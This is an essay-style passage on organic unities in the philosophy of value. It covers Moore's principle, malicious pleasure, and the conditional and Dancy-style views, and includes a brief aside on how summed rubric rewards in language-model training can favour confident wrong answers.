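# Whether a good part keeps its value inside a whole, and what this means for rewards built by summing

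## What it means for a part and a whole to have value

The theory of value is the branch of ethics concerned with which things are good or bad, and how good or bad they are. Many of the things people evaluate have parts, as a life has days and a painting has patches of colour, so the theory has to explain how the value of a whole depends on the values of its parts. The obvious proposal is to add up the values of the parts. Philosophers have argued about this proposal since 1903, when the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked it in his book *Principia Ethica*.

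The example philosophers return to most often is malicious pleasure, such as John's pleasure at Mary's pain. Almost everyone judges this to be bad, and almost everyone also thinks that pleasure, as a rule, is good. Is John's pleasure a good part of a bad whole, or is it not good there at all? Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, discusses the example at length and clarifies that the question is whether John's gloating makes the world worse, which leaves open whether it is good for John.

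### Kinds of value

A thing has instrumental value when it is good because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with a chain of questions. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. The chain has to stop somewhere, at a thing whose goodness does not come from anything further. Only that last link adds to the amount of value in the world. The earlier links are good because they lead to it, so counting them as well would count the same good several times.

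The puzzle about John remains even if his malicious pleasure has no consequences. Someone might condemn such pleasure as a habit that leads to cruelty, but this wouldn't resolve the puzzle, because it objects only to what the pleasure causes. Socrates makes a similar appeal to consequences in Plato's *Protagoras*, where he argues that people condemn the pleasures of food, drink and sex only for the pain and loss that follow.

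Whatever stands at the end of the chain has final value, which is value for its own sake. Many writers use "intrinsic value" as a synonym, but the two can differ. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself. Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, used the phrase in a strict sense, on which whether a thing has such value, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". The same thing therefore cannot have more intrinsic value in one set of circumstances than in another, and an exact duplicate of it must have exactly as much.

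Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, argued in 1983 that being valuable for one's own sake differs from being valuable because of one's own nature. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. If that pen is valuable for its own sake, its history makes it so, and a perfect duplicate would not share the value. The pen would then have final value without having intrinsic value in Moore's sense. A follower of the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross would reply that the value belongs to the fact that the pen played that role, not to the pen. If final value can depend on a thing's relations, John's pleasure might lose its value because of what it is directed at. Otherwise, it seems that the pleasure must keep whatever value it has.

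Contributory value is the difference a part makes to the value of the whole that contains it. *Organic Unities*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of an ugly patch of colour that makes a painting more beautiful. The patch is part of the beautiful painting, whereas the brush was only a means to it. Moore pointed out in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that a means can be taken away without changing the good thing it produced, but taking away a part of a good whole leaves a different whole.

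Contributory value comes from comparing two wholes, so it does not determine what the part is worth in itself. Suppose Mary's suffering rates −10, and Mary's suffering with John gloating over it rates −15. (These numbers are made up, as Zimmerman says his own are.) Then John's gloating contributes −5. A philosopher can accept that figure and still hold that John's pleasure is worth +5 in itself.

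### Imagining a thing on its own

To find out what something like John's pleasure is worth in itself, Moore imagined it existing entirely alone and asked whether its existence would still be good. The test rules out things that are good only as means, because a universe containing only a heap of banknotes is no better than an empty one. Moore used a similar comparison of worlds to argue against hedonism, the doctrine that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake. A hedonist has to prefer a world of nothing but pleasure to a world with slightly less pleasure that also has knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty, and Moore found that absurd.

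The test cannot be carried out literally, because John's being pleased cannot exist without John or a time at which he is pleased. The philosopher Noah Lemos therefore distinguished two versions. In the ontological version, we imagine a world that contains only the thing in question. In the intentional version, we consider the thing under a given description and ignore everything else. Lemos and Zimmerman both prefer the intentional version. In John's case, it means considering the state "John is pleased" without asking what he is pleased about. Lemos judges that state good, but Zimmerman does not. Roderick Chisholm, the American philosopher who did most to develop Moore's ideas about wholes, also judged it good.

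Even if Lemos and Chisholm are right, a verdict about a thing in isolation may not hold elsewhere. Mark Schroeder points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* that the test becomes unreliable if a thing's value can depend on its surroundings. To get from "John's pleasure would be good alone" to "John's pleasure is good here", one needs the further premise that its value stays the same in both settings.

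### Invariabilism, additivism and atomism

Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, states that premise exactly. Invariabilism is the thesis that, for any x, the intrinsic value of x is the same in every context in which x appears. Additivism is a thesis about combination. Where x and y do not overlap, the intrinsic value of the whole they compose equals the intrinsic value of x plus the intrinsic value of y:

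$$V(x \text{ and } y) = V(x) + V(y)$$

The proviso about overlap prevents double counting. If three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30 make up a whole, an additivist will say that the whole is worth 60. But the pairs among the three goods are also parts of the whole, and adding their values of 30, 40 and 50 would bring the total to 180.

Together the two theses make up atomism. An atomist values each part once, in any convenient setting, and adds these values to get the value of any whole. Neither thesis entails the other, so someone can reject atomism by denying either one and keeping the other.

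Most philosophers reject the plain version of the view because it gives bad answers. Suppose again that Mary's pain is worth −10 and John's pleasure in it is worth +5. The sum is −5, which is less bad than Mary's pain by itself. So once Mary is suffering, John makes things better by enjoying it, and better still by enjoying it more. *Organic Unities* uses this case to argue against summing, since the malicious whole seems at least as bad as the suffering it contains. The problem is worse if John mistakenly believes that Mary is in pain, a possibility Chisholm and Lemos noted. His pleasure is just as malicious, but there is no suffering to offset it, so the atomist's sum is +5.

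The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Ross that does not depend on any choice of numbers. It involves a good person and a bad person, one of whom is happy and the other unhappy. Ross thought it better for the good person to be the happy one. Yet both arrangements contain one good character, one bad character, one person's happiness and one person's unhappiness. If those are the parts, the sum is the same in both arrangements, whatever values one assigns to them.

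A committed hedonist can accept all of this. In the simplest form of hedonism that Zimmerman describes, a pleasure's value is its duration multiplied by its intensity, so a pleasure of duration 10 and intensity 5 is worth 50 whether its object is a sunset or Mary's pain. Few philosophers agree, and the main dispute is over which part of atomism to revise.

Moore kept invariabilism and gave up additivism. He thought John's pleasure has the same value it would have anywhere, but the combination adds a badness of its own. The conditional view gives up invariabilism, so a pleasure that would be good elsewhere is bad, or at least not good, when its object is someone else's pain. Zimmerman thinks the bare state of John's being pleased is too unspecific to have any value, even zero, so both theses apply only to states specific enough to be good, bad or neutral. On the additive view, both theses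 hold if "part" is reinterpreted, because values sum once one picks the right parts.

Authors disagree about which of these positions to call "holism". Fletcher counts Moore as a holist because Moore rejected additivism, while Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts him as an atomist because he retained invariabilism.

### What counts as a part

In everyday use, a part is a piece of an object, such as half of a ball or a corner of a painting. Events have pieces too. In Judith Thomson's example, the run from A to B is one part of a run from A to B and back, and the run from B to A is another. This is the most natural sense of "part", but Zimmerman cannot see how it applies to John's being pleased at Mary's pain, which does not divide into one stretch of being pleased and a later stretch of "at Mary's pain".

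A part can also be a component of a state of affairs, meaning a way things are or could be. If Dave drinks water and Fiona eats fish, these two states are components of a combined state. Mary's being in pain and John's being pleased can combine in the same way, but the result is not yet malicious pleasure, because it would also hold if John were pleased about the weather while Mary suffered in another town. An atomist who adds −10 to +5 is valuing this looser combination rather than malicious pleasure.

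Zimmerman counts a less specific state as part of a more specific one, which is an odder sense of "part" but the one that fits John's case best. If John is pleased at Mary's pain, it follows that he is pleased, which is a less specific description of the same situation. His being pleased is therefore part of his malicious pleasure. Mary's being in pain is not part of it, because John can gloat over a pain that never occurred.

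The choice among these senses affects what there is to add. The two halves of a ball don't overlap, so their weights can simply be added. But a proposition overlaps with a vaguer version of itself, so anyone summing the values of propositions has to say which ones to include.

### Rewards that add up scores

Engineers who train language models face a similar problem. A language model is a program that replies to a request by writing text one fragment at a time, picking each fragment according to probabilities. A very large set of adjustable numbers inside the program determines those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, and a scoring procedure assigns it a single number, its reward. The training software then changes the adjustable numbers slightly so that responses with high rewards become more likely and responses with low rewards less likely. Over many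 rounds, the model's writing shifts toward whatever earns a high reward.

A response can be good or bad in several respects, so the reward often combines several scores. Call the scores $s_1$ to $s_n$ and give each a weight, $w_1$ to $w_n$, according to how much it is supposed to matter. The summed reward is then

$$R = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

The scores may come from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge, usually another language model, uses to mark the response.

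Suppose a rubric scores answers about medicines out of 10, with 6 points for the correct dose, 2 for naming a source and 2 for an assured tone. An answer with the wrong dose and no source earns 2 if its tone is assured and 0 if its tone is hesitant. If the model produces both wrong answers, the assured one gets the higher reward, although the hesitant one would be safer for a patient because its tone at least invites them to check it. The arithmetic is the same as in John's case, where the sum improved as he enjoyed Mary's pain more.

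A reward is a number chosen to steer training, not a value in the philosophers' sense, so nobody has to believe that an assured tone is good for its own sake to give it 2 points. But whoever writes the rubric still has to decide what assurance is worth in a wrong answer, and the options resemble the philosophers' positions. Assurance could keep its 2 points, with a separate penalty for combining it with error. It could earn points only when the dose is right. Or "assured tone" may not be specific enough to deserve any score, in which case the rubric needed a criterion such as "states the correct dose with assurance" from the start.

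## Moore's view: the part keeps its value and the whole adds its own

Moore's first example of a whole worth more than its parts is the experience of something beautiful. He wrote in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that being conscious of a beautiful object has great intrinsic value, while the same object has comparatively little if nobody is aware of it, and most people would say none. The experience has two parts, the object and the consciousness of it, so if values sum, the consciousness must account for the rest of the experience's value.

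If an unseen painting is worth 1, seeing it is worth 20 (both numbers are invented), and the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, then consciousness must be worth 19. Noticing a kerbstone also involves consciousness, and a kerbstone is about as neutral as an object can be, so it would not lower the total. Noticing a kerbstone should therefore be worth about 19 too, which is implausible. Moore concluded that adding the value of consciousness to the value of the painting cannot explain the value of seeing the painting.

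Moore uses the low value of consciousness beside a kerbstone as evidence of its value beside a painting. This works only if consciousness is worth the same in both places, a premise he had not yet stated. Someone who thought consciousness was worth 19 with a beautiful object and almost nothing with a dull one could still add up the values of the parts to get the value of the whole. So the example counts against atomism, but Moore needed separate grounds for claiming that the part's value stays the same.

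Moore thought the value of a whole could differ from the sum of its parts' values in almost any direction. Two good things might form a whole immensely better than their sum, two bad things might form one much worse than theirs, and something very good or very bad might consist only of things with no value of their own. He was less sure that adding something bad could improve a good whole, or that two bad things could make a good one, though he thought both were possible.

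### Parts, means and a severed arm

Moore held that a part "retains exactly the same value" inside a valuable whole as outside it. The painting is part of a valuable whole, the seeing of it, but it doesn't follow that the painting has some of that whole's goodness. Moore compared this inference to arguing that because two stones are two in number, each stone is two. The comparison shows that the inference is invalid, but it doesn't establish his rule. Some features of a whole do pass to its parts (if a desk is in Cambridge, so are its drawers), so the rule still needs an argument that value is more like number than like location.

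On Moore's rule, the painting seems like a mere means, because it is worth little itself but is necessary for something valuable. Moore accepted the likeness, but a means such as a brush is necessary only because of how nature works, whereas seeing a real painting would require the painting under any laws of nature. Moore's rule also implies that a thing can be much more desirable in one setting than in another while its own value stays the same. For example, it is better to have a painting in a gallery than in a vault, because in the gallery it can form part of something better.

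Philosophers influenced by Hegel were already calling wholes "organic" when Moore wrote, and he complained that they confused three ideas: that the parts of a whole depend on each other causally, as the organs of a body do; that a part has no meaning or nature apart from its whole; and that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore wanted to use the word only for the third. He thought the second contradicted itself. To say that an arm is part of a body, we must have the arm in mind and say that it belongs to the body. If belonging to the body were already part of what we had in mind, we would be talking about something else, the arm together with its belonging.

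Moore denied that a severed arm supports the Hegelians. We still call it an arm although it can't grip or feel, so it is natural to say that the arm would not be what it is outside the body. But Moore argued that the dead arm never was part of the body. It shares some constituents with the living arm, and those are exactly the same whether or not they belong to a body. The living arm's other features have stopped existing. They depended on the body by causal necessity, but we can imagine without contradiction a detached arm that kept them. Moore added that even that arm might have no value in itself, however valuable the body. Saying that it has value "as a part" only means that it is part of something that has value.

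The Idealists Moore was attacking, such as F. H. Bradley, had their own version of the principle of organic unities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), they held that parts lose their values, and even their identities, in the larger whole, so nobody could calculate its value from theirs. In Moore's version, the parts keep their values and identities, and the calculation is possible. But his argument about the arm concerns its identity, so a critic can agree that the same arm could exist on or off the body and still hold that it would be worth more on the body.

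### Why the same thing cannot change in value

To answer that critic, Moore needs the claim that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, points out that Moore relied on this claim in 1903, in the isolation test and in his account of wholes, but did not state it until 1922. Hurka found no clear anticipation of it in earlier writers, who seemed to allow, for instance, that a belief could be more valuable for being true, or a pleasure worse for belonging to a bad person.

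In the 1922 essay, Moore explained the claim with a patch of yellow. Any patch exactly like it would also be yellow, whatever surrounded it, even in a universe with different laws of nature. Being surrounded by a red ring is different, because two patches can be exactly alike even if only one has a ring. Moore thought goodness and beauty are like yellowness in this respect.

On this picture, what John is pleased about is like the red ring. His pleasure at Mary's pain might be just like a pleasure he takes in someone's happiness, and if so the two have the same value. The encyclopedia entry *Organic Unities* suggests that this commitment probably explains Moore's enthusiasm for organic wholes, since he had to find the badness of malicious pleasure outside the pleasure itself. But one could question the comparison with the ring by arguing that what a pleasure is about is part of its nature,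 so enjoying someone's pain is never exactly like enjoying someone's happiness.

Moore supported his claim mainly by considering a theory he rejected, on which "better" just means "more favoured in the struggle for existence". This theory makes goodness objective, because it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. But a type of human being favoured under some conditions might die out under others, so the same type could be better in one place and worse in another. Moore expected people who insist that goodness is objective to dislike this theory as much as they dislike subjective ones. He inferred that they really care about value not varying with circumstances.

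That may be right about many of them, but it is weaker evidence that everything valuable for its own sake has its value in this way. Someone who holds that John's pleasure is bad because of its object, whatever anybody feels about it, has a fully objective view of the pleasure without Moore's restriction. Moore also admitted that he did not know what kind of necessity he meant when he said that an exact duplicate "must" have the same value. He did not mean that duplicates always happen to have it, or that causal laws guarantee it, and he could not see how to derive it from logic. Ross accepted the restriction anyway, while A. C. Ewing, a later British philosopher, thought that a theory of value does better if some relations can count.

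Under this restriction, any extra value must belong to the whole and not to its parts. In Hurka's example, *a* and *b* would each be worth 5 alone, but they are worth 15 when some relation *R* joins them. The extra 5 could come from a rise in the value of *a* from 5 to 10, a kind of change that Korsgaard and Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, allow. Moore cannot accept this, because *R* is external to *a*. But *R* is internal to the whole that consists of *a* and *b* so related, so that whole can have the extra 5 units without depending on anything outside it.

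### Value as a whole and value on the whole

Moore called the extra amount the value of a thing "as a whole", and the total its value "on the whole". With two parts, the relation between them is

$$V_{\text{on the whole}} = V(x) + V(y) + V_{\text{as a whole}}$$

Moore still adds, but one of the amounts he adds belongs to the whole rather than to any part. In the beauty case this amount is nearly the entire total, because the object and the consciousness are worth so little by themselves. Separating the value of the parts from the amount the whole adds matters more when the parts are seriously good or bad, as in Moore's main illustration, the punishment of a wicked person.

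Wickedness is bad, and so is the pain of punishment, but Moore thought that the two together can be less bad than wickedness alone, even if the punishment deters no one. Suppose the wickedness is worth −10, the pain is worth −4, and their combination as a whole adds +6. The total is −8, which is still bad but better than the −10 for unpunished wickedness. If the pain is worth −9 instead, the total is −13, and the punishment has made things worse. Moore accepted that punishment improves matters only if the pain is not too intense, and he saw no reason to think that the combination is ever good on the whole.

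This is a restrained form of retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. *Retribution and organic unities (2006)* points out that Moore's principle excludes any version on which punishing a guilty person is itself an intrinsic good. The pain is as bad as it would be anywhere else, and the good lies in its falling on someone who deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this in Moore's favour. If deserved pain became good, the right response to it would be plain joy, which seems wrong. A mix of satisfaction that justice is being done and sorrow at the pain seems better, and the sorrow makes sense if the pain is still bad. This is probably the best case for Moore's view, because the part's fixed value fits what many people think one ought to feel.

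Malicious pleasure is a harder case for Moore. In Zimmerman's numerical version of Moore's treatment, John's being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10 on the whole, and his being pleased is worth +5. If no other part has any value, the combination must be worth −15 as a whole. Mary's pain, as before, is not one of the parts.

The −15 belongs to the whole, but its size has to depend on how strong the part is, in this case John's pleasure. Moore held that, for a given amount of pain, cruelty is worse the more the cruel person enjoys it. Suppose John's enjoyment doubles, from +5 to +10. If the combination stayed at −15, the total would improve from −10 to −5, so John's extra enjoyment would make things better. To avoid this, the value of the combination has to fall by more than the value of the pleasure rises. It might fall to −30, for example, for a total of −20.

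Several organic unities can also share a part. In Fletcher's example, A takes pleasure in believing that B admires him. Most people think this pleasure is worth more if B admires A than if B is indifferent to him or loathes him, although it may feel the same to A in all three cases. Moore has to give the pleasure a constant value, which Fletcher sets at +5, and attribute the differences to the wholes. Subtracting the values of the parts from Fletcher's total for each whole gives the value that belongs to the combination itself.

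| B's real attitude to A | A's pleasure | B's attitude | Sum of the parts | Value as a whole | Value on the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | +5 | +5 | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| Indifference | +5 | 0 | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Loathing | +5 | −5 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

When B loathes A, the values of the pleasure and the loathing cancel, so the entire −10 comes from the combination. When B is indifferent, the combination subtracts 2 units even though neither part is bad.

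### Outweighing and defeat

Someone who enjoys lunch with a toothache has a good thing and a bad thing at once. If the toothache is bad enough, it outweighs the lunch, and addition alone explains why. Chisholm called wholes like this mere sums. He thought malicious pleasure works differently, because John's state has no second part bad enough to outweigh the pleasure. The goodness of the pleasure doesn't show up in the value of the whole, and Chisholm called this defeat.

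Zimmerman distinguishes degrees of defeat. If John's pleasure is worth +5 and the whole is good but worth only +2, the whole mitigates the pleasure's goodness. If the whole is not good, it nullifies that goodness, and if the whole is bad, it inverts it. For Moore and Chisholm, the pleasure is good even when the whole is bad. Zimmerman finds this odd because he sees nothing to celebrate in John's gloating, but Noah Lemos argues in *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil* that the charge of "evaluative schizophrenia" is not a good reason to give up the principle.

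A whole can also add to the value of its good parts. One example is the principle that variety is better than uniformity. Chisholm took it from Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher whose theory of value he developed. On this principle, a beautiful painting together with an equally beautiful piece of music is better than two equally beautiful paintings, even though the values of the parts add up to the same sum.

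A whole can defeat a bad part too, as when an ugly patch of colour makes a painting more beautiful. Chisholm used this to address the problem of evil, the question of how a perfectly good and all-powerful God could permit anything bad. Saying that the good in the world outweighs the evil is a weak answer, because the good without the evil would have been better still, and an all-powerful God could presumably have created that. On Chisholm's definition, when a whole that is not bad defeats an evil, no part of that whole is better than the whole. So nobody could improve matters by keeping the good parts and leaving out the evil. Forgiveness is a plausible example, since there is nothing to forgive unless someone has done wrong.

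Floyd (2019), in *Organic Unities: A Response to the Problem of Evil*, uses this to argue against J. L. Mackie, who held that God and evil are logically incompatible. Floyd's premises are that God can coexist with anything good, and that some possible wholes, such as mercy and self-sacrifice, are good although they have evil parts. It follows that God can coexist with those wholes, and so with the evil in them.

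Mackie's defenders can object that a perfectly good God could not coexist with a good whole containing evil if a better whole without evil was available. Floyd therefore needs the stronger claim that some wholes containing evil are at least as good as anything God could have put in their place. Even with that claim, the argument establishes only that God and some evil could exist together. An appeal to organic unities in general cannot settle the much harder question of whether any good whole defeats the suffering of a child with cancer.

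Moore's principle makes the argument possible, but he rejected this use of it. He thought that compassion for someone's pain is good, but usually less good than the pain is bad. If the pain is worth −10 and the compassion +4, the compassion improves a world that already contains the pain, but a world with neither would be better still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conclusion that no argument of this type justifies even the smallest of the world's evils. He took a similar view of punishment, thinking that its pain improves a situation that would have been better never to arise.

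### Where the extra value comes from

Moore's formula fits every case, and critics find this suspicious. The value of a thing as a whole is whatever remains after subtracting the values of the parts from the total, so some number always makes the sum come out right. If John's pleasure were said to be worth +500, the combination could be worth −510. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* describes Moore as supposing that pleasure at suffering is "exactly bad enough to outbalance" the good of the pleasure in it. This may only record that malicious pleasure is bad, without explaining why.

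No judgement about a total could refute Moore, so agreement with our judgements about totals is not evidence for fixed values either. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the 1922 claim about intrinsic nature or the sorrow that seems appropriate to deserved pain. A Moorean can also reply that the extra amounts follow a pattern. Moore held that it is good to love what is good or hate what is evil, and bad to love what is evil or hate what is good. These principles explain in advance why malicious pleasure and envy are bad and why compassion is good, so a Moorean does not have to invent a new amount for each case. But they give only the direction of the extra value, not its size. They also don't favour Moore over someone who thinks that the pleasure itself turns bad, since that person can use the same principles to say when it does.

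Zimmerman suspects instead that the −15 belongs to a part that nobody has counted. One candidate he considers is Mary's pain, which might be part of John's state as the thing he is pleased about, even if she isn't really in pain. Others are John's experiencing an inappropriate emotion and the relation between the other parts. If any of these is a part worth −15, the values sum and there is no organic unity to explain.

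Ross had already replied to the suggestion about relations. He wrote that a whole may owe some of its value to certain elements being present together, but that this "co-presence of its elements cannot fairly be called another element". Three notes played together make a chord, and their being together isn't a fourth note. Zimmerman accepts this for objects but finds it less clear for states. A relation in general cannot be part of John's state, but a particular instance of it might be. He doesn't claim that any of the candidates succeeds, and anyone who relies on one needs an account of parts that allows it. Ross's reply still rightly places the burden of proof on those who count the relation as a part. Unless they have an independent reason to count it, doing so seems to be a way to save the claim that the whole's value is the sum of its parts' values.

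Fletcher objects that Moore changes the subject. We began by judging that A's pleasure was better in one situation than in another. Moore instead assigns different values to three wholes and says that the pleasure was worth +5 all along. Fletcher also considers a punishment whose victim turns out to be innocent. When we learn this, we seem to change our minds about the infliction of that pain, not about some larger thing that contains it.

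Fletcher was answering Campbell Brown (2007), who argued in *Two kinds of holism about values* that Moore's view avoids multiplying values needlessly. On Moore's view each thing has one value, whereas his rivals give it a new one in every context. Fletcher replies that the Moorean needs a new whole for every context that makes a difference, so the view is no simpler. He seems right about that, but his complaint about changing the subject is less decisive. When people say that a pleasure is worse in a certain situation, it is often unclear whether they are judging the pleasure or the situation.

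In 2013, Daniel Halliday offered invariabilists some help by proposing a source for the extra value. A part can have extrinsic value, which it owes to its relations with other things. When those things lie inside the same whole, the relations are internal to the whole, so the part's extrinsic value can contribute to the whole's intrinsic value. For instance, John's pleasure could be extrinsically bad because of its object while keeping its intrinsic value, and this badness would count toward the intrinsic badness of the state of gloating.

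Halliday's proposal largely explains where the −15 comes from. Its drawback is that it gives the part a value that varies with its surroundings, which is close to what Moore's opponents wanted, though it keeps Moore's rule by calling that value extrinsic. Halliday allows that Moorean and conditional accounts might coexist.

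## The conditional view: the part's value changes with its surroundings

Moore had to say that John's pleasure is good even while he gloats over Mary's pain. On the conditional view, the pleasure itself is bad in this case. If his gloating is worth −10, then the pleasure is worth −10, and the combination has no separate badness.

The conditional view also handles the intensity of John's pleasure more naturally than Moore's does. When John's enjoyment doubled, Moore had to lower the value of the combination by more than the pleasure gained. A conditional theorist can say that malice reverses the value of a pleasure and doubles its size, so +5 becomes −10 and +10 becomes −20. A Moorean could write an equally short rule (the combination is worth −3 times the pleasure), so neither view has simpler arithmetic. But the conditional view also explains why more enjoyment is worse, because it treats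 the enjoyment itself as the bad thing.

Olson (2004), in *Intrinsicalism and conditionalism about final value*, argues for the conditional view from the connection between final value and the attitudes appropriate to it. He thinks that Moore's approach puts value in the wrong place, is less economical, and leads to the "evaluative schizophrenia" of welcoming John's pleasure while deploring his gloating. The complaint about divided attitudes is persuasive in John's case, since people who object to gloating usually object to the enjoyment. It is weaker for deserved punishment, where a divided attitude seems right.

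### Happiness and the good will

Kant held an early version of the conditional view. He thought that only a good will, roughly a commitment to acting morally, is good without qualification. People want happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought it was good only when a good will accompanied it. He wrote that an impartial spectator takes no delight in the unbroken prosperity of someone who has no trace of a good will.

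Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, drew on Kant to distinguish valuing a thing for its own sake from the thing's having its value in itself. On her reading of Kant, we value happiness for its own sake, but its value comes from another source. So the fact that people want pleasure for its own sake doesn't show that a pleasure keeps its value in every setting, as Moore needs John's pleasure to do.

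Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, considers three explanations of how the value of happiness depends on the good will. Happiness might help people do their duty, a good person might deserve it, or a good person's choosing it might make it good. Kant shows little interest in the first. Langton thinks Kant's main reason is desert, while Korsgaard emphasises choice.

The conditional view is stronger when the condition is desert rather than choice. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, object that Korsgaard's talk of a "source" of value is ambiguous. Whether a chess move is legal depends on the move and the position on the board, but those features matter only because of human conventions. Similarly, our choices might give happiness its value even if we choose it entirely for what it is like in itself. Its value would then still depend only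 on its own features, as Moore required. If desert is the condition, though, two people's happiness could be exactly alike and differ in value because only one of them deserves it.

Korsgaard's later work departs further from Moore. In *Natural History of the Good Selections* (2025), taken from a book in progress, she argues that everything good must be good for someone, and that this explains why it is good. Moore asked whether John's pleasure is good absolutely. On her view, any answer would have to start from whom it is good for.

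### The pen, the dress and the wilderness

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, used examples of valuable objects to argue that a thing's value for its own sake might rest partly on its relations to other things, and sometimes even on its usefulness. One example is the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Although that use is long past, Kagan suggests that the world is still richer for the pen's continued existence.

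Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. One could object that people value the dress only as a means of feeling connected to her. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain why people came to care about the dress without making it a mere means. They also borrow John O'Neill's example of a wilderness that is valuable because humans have never touched it. It would keep its value even if nobody could ever visit it.

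In *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, Miles Tucker (2017) replies that the pen and the dress fail the conditional theorists' own tests for final value. On one test, a thing has final value only if that value does not derive from the value of something else. Kagan says that the pen's final value comes from its usefulness in freeing the slaves. But the pen was useful only because their freedom was valuable, so its value derives from the value of that freedom. Similarly, the dress would have a different value if Diana had been a villain. Tucker argues that the other accounts of final value, such as the one that requires that it be fitting to care about the thing for its own sake, exclude these examples for much the same reason.

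A conditional theorist could weaken the test, so that final value need only be *partly* independent of the value of other things. Tucker answers that a knife's usefulness would then count as final value, because it depends partly on the knife's shape. He thinks the pen and the dress have sentimental value instead. In one of Langton's examples, Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not for its own sake or for its effects. People may value Diana's dress in much the same way.

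Tucker's argument seems right about the pen and probably about the dress. It has less force against the wilderness example, since being untouched doesn't consist in a relation to something else of value. The same goes for a rare stamp, although Zimmerman doubts that rarity could give a stamp final value when another relational feature, its usefulness for communication, does not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry but point out that one can equally ask why some of a thing's *intrinsic* features make it valuable and others don't.

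Ben Bradley replied to Kagan on Moore's behalf in *Is Intrinsic Value Conditional?* (2002). He later explained in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value* (2006) that a Moorean can say the value belongs to the state of affairs that Lincoln used the pen to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Moore likewise assigned the badness of malicious pleasure to the whole.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the order of explanation backwards, because if the wilderness's existence is valuable, that is because the wilderness itself is valuable. They also ask which state of affairs is supposed to have the value. It might be good that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist now that it has been made, or it might only be bad if someone destroyed it on purpose. A person could treasure the dress without thinking that the world is better for containing it.

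Bradley denies that the value of a state of affairs derives from the value of the thing it involves. Jane's being mildly happy for ten seconds is worth less than her being extremely happy for ten years, and her being extremely unhappy for ten years is worth less than either. All three involve Jane equally, so her own value can't explain the differences. He suggests there are two concepts of intrinsic value. People have the kind that calls for respect, and states of affairs have the kind that makes the world better. The pen might deserve careful treatment without adding anything to the value of the world, and Bradley thinks Kagan has to show that it adds something.

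This is a good reply about pens, but it matters less for malicious pleasure. John's being pleased is already a state of affairs, and a conditional theorist thinks that it makes the world worse when he is pleased at Mary's pain. Deciding whether objects such as pens have final value doesn't settle whether the conditional theorist is right about John's pleasure.

### Features that give value and features that affect it

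Dancy's version of the view instead distinguishes the features that give a thing its value from those that affect whether they can do so. Features of the second kind can belong to something else. For example, the pleasantness of a pleasure might be what normally makes it good. Malice can stop the pleasantness from making the pleasure good, so it need not be a separate bad thing to weigh against the pleasantness. Dancy can therefore agree with Moore that intrinsic value comes from a thing's own features, but deny that those features alone determine it.

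A Moorean may object that value of this kind isn't intrinsic. *Value Theory* (2014) describes two senses of "intrinsic" that would let both sides be right. In the strict sense, a state's intrinsic goodness can depend only on properties that don't involve its relations to other states. In the looser sense, it is the share of the world's goodness located in the state, whatever that share depends on. Dancy's claim is coherent in the looser sense, which allows a pleasure to be intrinsically good even if it is good only when a virtuous person has it.

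Dancy applies the same approach to reasons for action, where the effects are easier to see. A promise usually gives you a reason to do what you promised, but perhaps not if someone forced you to make it. Coercion is then a disabler, a condition that removes the reason without being a reason against acting. An enabler is a condition that lets a feature count when it otherwise wouldn't. Other conditions strengthen or weaken a reason, and Dancy calls the strengthening ones intensifiers.

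Dancy also distinguishes the value a part has in its surroundings from the value it contributes to the whole. As Fletcher explains, Dancy thinks a part can contribute less than it is worth in those surroundings. In an invented example, a joke is very funny at a certain point in a speech but distracts the audience from the argument, so it is worth 5 there but makes the speech only 3 better. A Moorean would count the joke's full 5 and subtract 2 for the combination. Dancy would instead say that the joke is worth 5 but contributes only 3, and that its surroundings can affect both amounts.

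Dancy holds that a part cannot contribute more value to a whole than it has in that whole, so a whole is never worth more than the sum of the values its parts have inside it. This fits the link he draws between values and reasons. If an ugly patch of colour makes a painting more beautiful, there is a reason to keep it, and he takes this to show that the patch has value in the painting. Moore could say that the patch improves the painting but is still worthless in itself.

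Giving up fixed values also means giving up Moore's isolation test as a guide to what a thing is worth elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that defenders of the conditional view must allow that we have direct insight into what is intrinsically good in a given setting. They could reply that we do seem to have such insight, since most people can tell that John's enjoyment is bad without first working out what it would be worth in an empty universe.

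### Adjusting first and adding afterwards

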